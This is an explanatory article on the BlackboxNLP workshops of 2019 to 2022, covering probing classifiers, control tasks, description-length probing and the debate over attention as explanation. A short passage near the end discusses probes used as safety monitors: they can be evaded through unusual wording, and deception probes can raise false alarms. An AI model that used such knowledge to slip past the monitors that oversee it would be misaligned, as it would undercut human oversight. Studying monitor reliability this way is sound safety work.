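# The BlackboxNLP workshops from 2019 to 2022: probing, attention and early causal methods

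## The four meetings and the question they shared

BlackboxNLP is a yearly workshop on what happens inside neural networks that process language. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech. Workshops in this field are usually one-day meetings held alongside a larger conference, and BlackboxNLP publishes its reviewed papers in its own volume. It first met in 2018, and the next four editions ran from Florence in 2019 to Abu Dhabi in 2022.

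By 2019 neural networks had become central to most language software, and they were more accurate than what they replaced. The organisers wrote in the preface to the BlackboxNLP (2019) proceedings that this accuracy had typically come "at the cost of our understanding of the system". They asked how to establish which representations and computations a network learns, and repeated the question in the same words in 2020 and 2021.

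The four workshops shared the question of what a network has learned and how we would know. The second part caused most of the difficulty, because what a network has learned is stored in millions of numbers set by training, and no programmer chose them for reasons that someone else could look up.

### BERT and a few terms

These papers most often study BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Google trained it largely by blanking out words in a large amount of text and having the model predict them. BERT processes a sentence in a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every word, using the lists from the layer below. This list is called the word's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. At the bottom, the numbers depend on little more than the word and its position. Higher up, they also reflect the rest of the sentence, so "bank" gets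 different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan".

The mixing between words happens in attention heads, and the smaller BERT has twelve in each layer. For each word, a head combines information from the words of the sentence in proportions called attention weights, which it recomputes for every input.

As Google released it, BERT can do little except fill in blanks. To make it more useful, researchers add a small classifier on top and continue training on labelled examples of one task. This is called fine-tuning, and it normally changes the numbers inside both BERT and the classifier. One popular task is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it or doing neither. "You have never outwitted me" contradicts "You outwitted me". "I have a house in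 Carrollton" is neutral given "I live in Carrollton", since the speaker might rent a flat.

### A hundred copies of one model

Standard test sets come from the same source as the training data, and a model can score well on them without having learned what they are meant to test. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) showed how little one can infer from such a score about what a model has learned. It was one of six papers the organisers chose for a talk at the 2020 workshop.

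McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference (NLI) a hundred times. Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same MNLI training examples, so the copies differed only in the order of those examples and the random initial weights of the small classifier added to BERT. They performed very similarly on MNLI's own held-out examples. All hundred scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. All hundred also mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 examples.

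They then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that an earlier team, also including McCoy and Linzen, had built to detect when a model relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. It fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%, because HANS has only two answers, "follows" and "does not follow". On pairs where the premise has a phrase in the middle, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

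The results on passive sentences are the most instructive, because the copies scored as a model would if it ignored grammar and checked for shared words. Every copy got at least 99% of pairs right when the correct answer was to accept the second sentence, as with "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". But no copy got more than 4% right when the correct answer was to reject it, as with "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

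The wide spread appeared in only one of HANS's six categories. Results in the other five were fairly consistent, though consistently bad in two of them. And 66% on the swaps is not far above chance, so it would be a stretch to say that the best copies had learned English syntax and the others had not. The experiment does show that models with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently on other sentences.

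McCoy and colleagues thought that training could probably reach many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and that chance decided which one a copy reached. They did not test this, but later work fits it well. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the same hundred models in 2022 by whether a path of low error connects one model's weights to another's. This produced essentially the same groups as sorting the models on the shared-words part of HANS. The copies that took the shortcut and those that partly avoided it therefore seem to be different solutions, not just better and worse attempts at the same one.

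Most earlier studies of BERT had examined either the model without fine-tuning or a handful of fine-tuned copies, often just one, and a finding about one copy may not hold for others.

Scores leave much unexplained, so researchers also have to look inside the model. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) observed that most recent analysis examined either a model's outputs or its hidden states, and they proposed studying attention as well. Researchers usually studied hidden states with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as part of speech from them. They disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Other researchers changed hidden states while the model was running and observed how the output changed.

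### The editions

The 2019 workshop was held with the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the later three were held with the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The numbers below are for archival papers, which are reviewed anonymously and printed in the proceedings. Each edition also had shorter abstracts that were not reviewed this way or printed in the proceedings.

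| Date | Place and format | Papers according to the preface | Papers printed | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2019 | Florence | 29 | 28 | Arianna Bisazza, Michael F. Bonner |
| 20 November 2020 | Online | 31, plus 1 from a shared project | 32 | Anna Rogers, Roger Levy, Idan Blank |
| 11 November 2021 | Punta Cana and online | 41, plus 2 through a separate review system | 43 | Sara Hooker, Ana Marasović, Willem Zuidema |
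| 8 December 2022 | Abu Dhabi and online | 33 | 37 | Lena Voita, Catherine Olsson, David Bau |

In two rows, the number of printed papers differs from the preface's count. The 2019 volume has one paper fewer than the 29 its preface reports. The ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, also gives 29 for that year on its *BlackboxNLP* page, but its totals for 2020 and 2021 are also one above the number of printed papers, presumably because it counts the front matter. The 2022 volume has four more papers than the preface's count. The preface to the BlackboxNLP (2022) proceedings counts 33 archival papers among the posters and lists four talks separately, so the extra four papers are probably the talks.

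The organisers split the programme of the 2020 online workshop into three blocks and ran everything twice so that people in any time zone could attend (BlackboxNLP, 2020). The 2021 workshop had a fully virtual programme, followed by a hybrid one on the same day.

Yonatan Belinkov and Dieuwke Hupkes helped to organise all four editions. Tal Linzen and Grzegorz Chrupała joined them in 2019. In 2020, Afra Alishahi, Yuval Pinter and Hassan Sajjad joined Belinkov, Hupkes and Chrupała (BlackboxNLP, 2020). Pinter and Sajjad stayed on for 2021, when Jasmijn Bastings, Emmanuel Dupoux and Mario Giulianelli joined (BlackboxNLP, 2021). In 2022 the other organisers were Bastings, Yanai Elazar, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe. Bastings, Pinter and Wiegreffe also took part in one of the debates the workshops hosted, publishing on whether attention provides explanations.

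The 2019 programme closed with a best paper award, and the 2020 organisers chose two outstanding papers. The 2021 best paper award went to Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich for *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (University of Zurich, *BlackboxNLP 2021 best paper award goes to Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich*, 2021). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, and researchers often check which of the two a model rates as more probable. Vamvas and Sennrich argued that this preference may not reflect what the model does when it generates its own text, and that such tests can give false positives. They recommended building the pairs from machine-generated sentences instead of human ones, because those are closer to what a model processes in use. McCoy and colleagues had the same worry about a different kind of test.

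### From brains to mechanisms

Judging by the invited talks, the organisers seem to have looked largely to linguistics and neuroscience for help in 2019. According to the abstracts on the BlackboxNLP (2019) website, Bisazza spoke about what a network shares between languages when it trains on several at once, and in particular whether it shares grammar or only vocabulary. Bonner spoke about human vision. Bonner's group had used brain scans to study how the visual cortex represents where a person could walk in a scene. The group also examined the inside of an artificial network, but as a model of the cortex.

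Two of the three speakers in 2020 took a similar approach. Levy used methods from psycholinguistics to check whether language models process sentences as people do. Blank wanted to use brain research to set reasonable expectations for language models, and to use the models to help predict brain responses.

The third was Rogers, whose talk was titled "When BERT plays the lottery, all tickets are winning!" The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that could match the whole if retrained alone. Rogers, Sai Prasanna and Anna Rumshisky hoped that such a subnetwork in BERT would show which parts its performance depends on. As Rogers recounts in an article of the same title in The Gradient, they repeatedly removed the attention heads and other blocks with the lowest importance scores, as long as the remainder kept 90% of the full model's performance. Across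 nine language tasks with five random starts each, the surviving parts differed from task to task and even between starts on the same task. Worse, for most tasks a random selection of parts of the same total size did nearly as well after retraining as the selection by importance.

This result helps people who want a smaller BERT but makes the model harder to understand. Either most of the parts duplicate one another, or the importance scores are too crude to tell them apart, and the experiment could not show which. The result also depends on the method. When the team removed individual small weights instead of whole blocks, the subnetworks were stable, and the selected ones did better than random ones.

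By 2022, all three invited speakers talked about how models work. Voita described how translation models develop during training, using both their internals and their outputs. Olsson, of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about a type of attention head, and Bau about editing a model's weights directly.

The 2021 speakers worked on varied topics that do not fit a simple progression from Bonner's brain scans to Bau's edits. Zuidema's lab combined interpretability with an interest in the brain, and Underline's *EMNLP 2021* (2021) lists a workshop talk by Zuidema called "Language, Brains & Interpretability", probably the one given at BlackboxNLP. According to BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and interpreting neural networks for NLP* (2021), Marasović was working on models that give readable explanations of their decisions, which concerns what people can follow as much as mechanism. Hooker worked on model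 compression, fairness and tools for auditing a model's behaviour. Eleven speakers are also a small sample from which to infer a trend, and the 2022 organisers still named psychology, linguistics and neuroscience among their sources of inspiration.

### Other work in the proceedings

Many papers had little to do with probes, attention or interventions, and many tested models' behaviour without examining their internals. In the BlackboxNLP (2019) proceedings, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal studied the errors still made by sentiment classifiers, programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Two years later, Pedinotti and colleagues tested BERT on metaphors and found that it could reproduce some human intuitions. Others worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In an abstract in the BlackboxNLP (2021) proceedings, Xie and colleagues showed that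 these attacks leave traces in a model's representations, and that a classifier can use the traces to identify properties of the attack method. In the same volume, Adly Templeton worked on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words in many systems. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers. Templeton used sparse coding to rewrite each list as a combination of a few items from a dictionary, which was built from the embeddings of words and from specific grammatical concepts. Each number in the new list measures how much of a particular word or grammatical concept is present. Models trained on these lists still performed well and were easier to interpret in human evaluations.

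## Probing classifiers and the arguments against them

To build a probe for part of speech, a researcher does the following:

1. Freeze the model, so that none of its numbers change from here on.
2. Run it on sentences in which people have already labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and save each word's hidden state at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the saved hidden states.
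4. Test it on words from new sentences.

The classifier never receives the sentence itself. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" but a verb in "they love it". A probe given just the hidden state for "love" can tell the two apart only if that state contains information about the neighbouring words. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and picks the label with the highest score. Larger probes are small neural networks, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. Probes can also take other inputs. For example, Clark and colleagues trained one on attention weights.

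When a probe accurately predicted a property from a model's hidden states, people often concluded that the hidden states encode the property and that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reported that a growing number of researchers were using probes to find out which information a model relies on. Either conclusion can be wrong even when the probe is very accurate.

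### Control tasks

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn distinctions that the model never learned. Suppose a hidden state encodes only which word it belongs to. A large enough probe could memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb, and it would score well even if the model did not distinguish nouns from verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels and kept that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

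They applied this to the first layer of ELMo, another language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the arbitrary one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that memorises so well might have reached that score largely by memorising.

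Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer is closer to the original words, so a probe can more easily identify the word and rely on that. When they put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6, so someone judging by accuracy alone might conclude that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

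Selectivity alone can't determine which probe to use. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simple probe scored 89.0% and a larger one 92.3%. But the larger probe scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still thought a larger probe could be the right choice for this task, because some information about sentence structure may be present in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

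Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states, so it doesn't measure the probe alone. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method that had looked the most selective in other tests scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, which made it look the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't encode random labels. That doubt seems justified, since the label depends only on which word it is, and hidden states usually contain that information.

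### Information and the cost of extracting it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of preferring simple probes. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the hidden state reduces one's uncertainty about the label. With T for the label and R for the hidden state, this is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

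where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once one knows the hidden state, both in bits. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it, since no probe can predict labels better on average than the hidden states allow. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view one should always use the best probe available, and deliberately weakening it only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also asked why anyone should penalise memorisation, given that people memorise much of what they know about words.

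Their next argument threatened the whole enterprise. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone, and processing can't add information about the label that the sentence didn't contain. Nor does BERT lose any, provided that it never gives two sentences the same hidden states, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. With S for the sentence, it follows that

I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

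The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, and a perfect probe would measure a property of English rather than of BERT. The proof does not depend on training, so it should hold equally for a BERT with random weights.

The proof is sound, but it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity for most of what people wanted from probes. A book in cipher contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly argues that some basic theorems of information theory, such as the one that processing data cannot add information, conflict with what we expect of machine learning.

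Pimentel and colleagues recognized this difficulty and called for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract. Their experiments, which compared a multilingual BERT with fastText in eleven languages, illustrate why. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText. But the estimated information about part of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The probes were imperfect and had limited data, so they couldn't extract all the information. For the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate was higher for BERT in all eleven languages, but by 12% at most.

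Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed a measure of this kind a month earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions need fewer bits. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total number of bits has to account for it.

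One of their two methods does this without sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, which takes about 5.5 bits per label if there are 45 possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to compress the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the description length, which is shorter when a probe needs fewer examples to learn the task.

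Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's control task, using a large probe. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embeddings, before the model has mixed in any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Kilobits, part of speech | Kilobits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

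At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels took far more bits to send. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the choice of probe. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave shorter description lengths for the real ones. Description length also separated trained from untrained models better than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech test, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word embeddings, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

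This answers the objection about mutual information, because two representations can contain the same information and differ greatly in how easily a probe can extract it. But description length depends on the kind of probe used, so the claim "the hidden states encode part of speech" has to be weakened to "a probe of this kind can easily learn part of speech from them".

### Harder examples and added noise

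Researchers usually test probes on examples much like the training data, which makes it hard to detect when a probe relies on shallow heuristics. At the 2021 workshop, Kunz and Kuhlmann (*Test Harder than You Train*) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. They reasoned that a probe that relies on grammatical information in BERT's hidden states should also do well on the hard examples.

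One task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a probe only on pairs of adjacent words and tested it on pairs at least five positions apart. It got no more than 46% right at any layer of BERT. When they added training pairs two positions apart, the best result rose to 62%. A probe trained on pairs at all distances got 85% right on the same test pairs, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the whole drop.

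They also trained part-of-speech probes only on words with their most common label, and tested them on words with less common labels. Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than in an ordinary test, and it was very low in BERT's early layers. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes on lower layers depend heavily on identifying the word. Splitting the data by sentence length instead made almost no difference for part of speech.

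BERT may still have learned the grammar in question. Some relations rarely hold between neighbouring words, so the first probe's training data may have contained few examples of them. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledged that a probe can fail because it relies on other features, even if the model encodes the relevant information. They worried more about the opposite error of crediting a model with knowledge that the probe had picked up from shallow cues.

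In *Probing with Noise*, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) tested whether information is carried by the direction or the length of a representation, treated as a vector in a space with many dimensions. They replaced one or the other with random values, retrained the probe, and compared the result with the score on the original representation. They used ten tasks, with fifty training runs per condition, and made the sentence representations by averaging word representations from BERT or from GloVe, an older set of fixed word embeddings.

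Nearly all the information was in the vector's direction, but its length carried a little too. In one task, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.938 with BERT's original vectors, 0.556 when the direction was random but the length was kept, and 0.497 when both were random. Sentences with swapped words tended to have shorter vectors. With GloVe, length carried some information about how many words the sentence had, but none about swaps.

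These effects are small, and randomising only the length barely changed BERT's score on the swaps. But they matter to anyone who compares representations by cosine similarity, a common measure that ignores length. The design is also useful because it compares a representation with damaged copies of itself, which removes the need to find another model that would be a fair baseline.

### What fine-tuning does to the results

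Two papers at the 2020 workshop examined whether probe scores change when a model learns something new, as they should if probes measure what the model has learned.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: MNLI, question answering on Wikipedia passages, and parsing the grammatical structure of sentences. Most probe scores barely changed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the part-of-speech score fell from 97.53 to 97.36 and the score for grammatical relations from 95.45 to 94.94. The largest drop across the eight probing tasks was 2.9 points, after fine-tuning on question answering. Giving BERT random weights lowered scores by 6 to 41 points. Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for identifying phrases by 4.35 points, as one would expect.

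Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger changes that were harder to interpret. They probed whole sentences with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A sentence probe needs a single list of numbers, which they obtained either from the hidden state of a marker at the start of the sentence or by averaging the hidden states of the whole sentence. After they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a probe for swapped words improved by 4.7 points in the upper layers with the start marker, but by only 1.5 points with the average.

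If BERT had learned new grammar, both methods should probably have shown the gain. Mosbach and colleagues thought the marker had instead started to collect more information from the rest of the sentence. In RoBERTa, the marker's attention in the last three layers was spread over more words after the same fine-tuning, which supported this explanation.

Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment had the opposite effect. The probe for swapped words lost 4.6 points on BERT's upper layers and 7.2 on RoBERTa's when it used the start marker. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the information was gone or a linear probe could no longer extract it. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, later found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves the original arrangement of the data. This makes wholesale loss of the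 information less likely, but it doesn't show what happened to word order.

### Decodable but not needed

Merchant and colleagues' results make it harder to infer from an accurate probe that a model uses the information the probe detects. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT's hidden states still contained plenty of grammatical information. Yet most of McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, usually relied on the shared-words shortcut. The models apparently had grammatical information available but made little use of it.

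Ravichander and colleagues tested the inference directly. They selected MNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They trained some models on these pairs and others on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs, then probed both groups for tense.

In one type of model, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on the past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training, where chance was 50%. The results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural, at 78.8% and 79.5%. The probe can't have reached these scores by memorising words, because the words that revealed the answer in its training data didn't appear in its test data.

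Most of the information seems to have come from the models' pretrained GloVe word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a model on MNLI starting from random embeddings, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But this was still above chance, and models trained from scratch also encoded properties that their task didn't require.

These were small models of an older type, and Ravichander and colleagues left BERT-like models to future work, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of model. One clear case in which a probe finds a property that the task didn't need is enough to show that a probe's accuracy alone can't establish that a model uses what the probe finds. It doesn't show that models generally ignore what probes find. Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing its hidden states and checking whether its output changes. Amnesic probing does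 this by removing the property from the hidden states.

Belinkov, who worked on this experiment, reviewed the field in the survey *Probing Classifiers: Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances* (2021). Its citations include amnesic probing and Pareto probing, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The defensible position after these disputes is that a probe with good controls can show that information is easy to extract, but a claim that the model uses that information needs further evidence.

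### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use probes, now on much larger models, and have compared them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, much as Templeton did with word embeddings. Its users hope each item will match a recognisable concept. If so, a probe that uses these items should need less data and be less prone to error.

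Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. These probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Sparse autoencoders may still help people explore a model when they don't know what to look for. An ordinary probe can't do this because someone has to choose its labels first.

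Probes also serve as monitors. A developer can train one to recognise dangerous requests, for example, and run it with little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states. The mutual information argument, that the text contains the same information as the hidden states, hardly matters here because the developer wants an efficient and reliable signal.

Memorisation and harder examples matter more when a probe is used as a monitor than when it predicts part of speech. A probe that has only learned which words tend to occur in dangerous requests will flag a chemistry textbook and miss a dangerous request in unusual wording. People trying to get past a monitor will look for such wording, so testing on examples like the training data will overstate how well the monitor works.

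Ravichander and colleagues' objection applies whenever someone treats a probe's alarm as evidence of what the model is doing. A deception probe might raise an alarm because the model is deceiving its user, or because the user asked it to summarise a novel about a con artist.

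## Attention weights as explanations

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each word's hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, the head compares that word's query with the key of every word j in the sentence and turns the results into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

The dot product q_i · k_j multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. BERT also divides it by a constant first. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights for word i add up to 1. The head's output for word i is the average of the values in these proportions:

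o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

An attention weight explains little unless one also knows the value it multiplies. The weights look like an explanation because every word gets one and together they make 100%. If a head puts 0.9 on "awful" and 0.1 on "film", "awful" looks like the reason for a negative verdict. If both words have the value (3, 1), however, the output is 0.9 × (3, 1) + 0.1 × (3, 1) = (3, 1). Swapping the weights would make "film" look like the reason, but the output would still be (3, 1), so the rest of the network would receive the same numbers. If the value for "film" were (1, 5) instead, the swap would change the output from (2.8, 1.4) to (1.2, 4.6).

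Researchers have used attention weights to support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the weights match grammatical relations, such as those between verbs and their objects. The second is that they explain a prediction faithfully, meaning that they reflect how the model reached it. The third is that they give a plausible explanation, one that people find convincing whether or not it is faithful.

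### Heads that match grammatical relations

At the 2019 workshop, Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT's attention heads correspond to grammatical relations. In the type of grammar they used, every word but one depends on another word, as an object depends on its verb. They took the word with the largest weight as a head's prediction, which required no training, and checked the predictions against labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal. For each relation, the baseline picked the word at whichever fixed distance worked best, such as the next word.

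| Relation | Best head | Fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| "The" or "a" and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Picking the best of 144 heads for each relation inflates the scores slightly, but it can't explain a 47-point gap over the baseline for direct objects. BERT received no grammatical labels in training, so it must have learned this relation from raw text. Still, no single head did well on grammar as a whole, and for some relations even the best head hardly beat the baseline.

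BERT's input has a separator, a special marker, at the end of each text. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to separators, although a segment of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) contained only two. Clark and colleagues considered whether separators collect information about the whole segment. Separators could collect little from other tokens, because when a head updated a separator, over 90% of its attention went to the separators themselves.

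They suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's output. This supports the no-op idea, though it doesn't test the effect of removing that attention altogether. A head can do nothing in this way if the separator's value is close to zero. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to consider the size of the transformed vectors as well as the weights.

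To measure what the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all of them to predict which word each word depends on. They reported the percentage it got right, called the unlabelled attachment score because the probe doesn't have to name the relation. The probe scored 77 with attention weights and GloVe word embeddings, and 61 with attention weights alone. A small network given only word embeddings and the distance between words scored 58. Much of the 77 is therefore achievable without BERT, but attention adds a good deal to it.

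In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) built sentence trees from attention without training anything on grammar, which avoided the usual doubts about probes. They examined translation models with 96 attention heads each. In about two thirds of the heads, runs of neighbouring words attended to the same position, and these runs often looked like phrases. They kept only the largest weight for each word, treated every run as a candidate phrase, added up the evidence from all heads, and chose the tree with the best total score.

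They compared the extracted trees with those of a standard parser, using a score that combines the share of extracted phrases compatible with the parser's tree and the share of the parser's phrases compatible with the extracted tree. English trees scored up to 32.8%, against 26.8% for the best baseline, and German trees up to 43.6%, against 34.8%. With random weights in the translation model, the English score was 22.3%. The extracted trees evidently reflect some grammar, but the English result is weaker than it looks because the baselines were balanced trees. The parser's English trees branch strongly to the right, so a simple right-branching tree would probably have been harder to beat.

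Neither experiment explains a prediction, and Clark and colleagues didn't claim to explain one. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, and considered a head that tracks a grammatical relation an important finding even if the model doesn't always use it for a particular task. Mareček and Rosa also warned that attention to a word's position isn't the same as attention to the word, because the hidden state at that position usually contains information about other words too.

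### The case against attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took on the claim of faithfulness. They mostly studied recurrent networks, an older type that processes a text one word at a time. Theirs ran over the text in both directions, so each hidden state could reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states, and a classifier made a prediction from the average. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

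1. If attention weights faithfully explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If they do, different weights should also lead to different predictions. Otherwise the different weights would explain the same prediction equally well.
3. Neither condition holds consistently, so attention weights don't provide faithful explanations.

They tested the first premise by comparing each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word, and with the effect of deleting the word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree fully and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that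 processes each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. This suggests that attention is harder to interpret when the hidden states mix information from many words.

They tested the second premise by shuffling the weights a hundred times for each text while leaving the hidden states alone. Often the prediction barely moved, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, most of the attention was originally on the word "waste". When they moved it to "was", the model gave the same score of 0.01, close to the most negative possible.

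The two-word example suggests that this can happen because, when hidden states are alike, changing their weights barely changes their average. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who found that the hidden states of such networks were very similar. When they trained networks to have more varied hidden states, erasing the ones with high attention weights changed decisions more easily.

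Jain and Wallace also found exceptions. In hospital records of patients with diabetes, a few words probably revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. They acknowledged that gradients aren't a ground truth, that many irrelevant words might lower the correlations, and that the attention layer might never produce the weights they had found.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

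Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this last concession the main point of their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but disputed the second premise. A model's attention weights come from parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce all the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't refute it. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and many ways of averaging 179 hidden states give the same single number.

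In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to give every word the same weight and check whether the model's F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes dataset, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news datasets. Changing a model's attention can't reveal much if the model does equally well without it, so they dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

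They also measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight more models from different random starts. The weights were quite stable on short film-review sentences but varied considerably for patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

In their third test, they gave the attention weights from a trained recurrent network to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help the simpler model. The last row of the table uses weights from the fourth test, in which they trained a model to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights.

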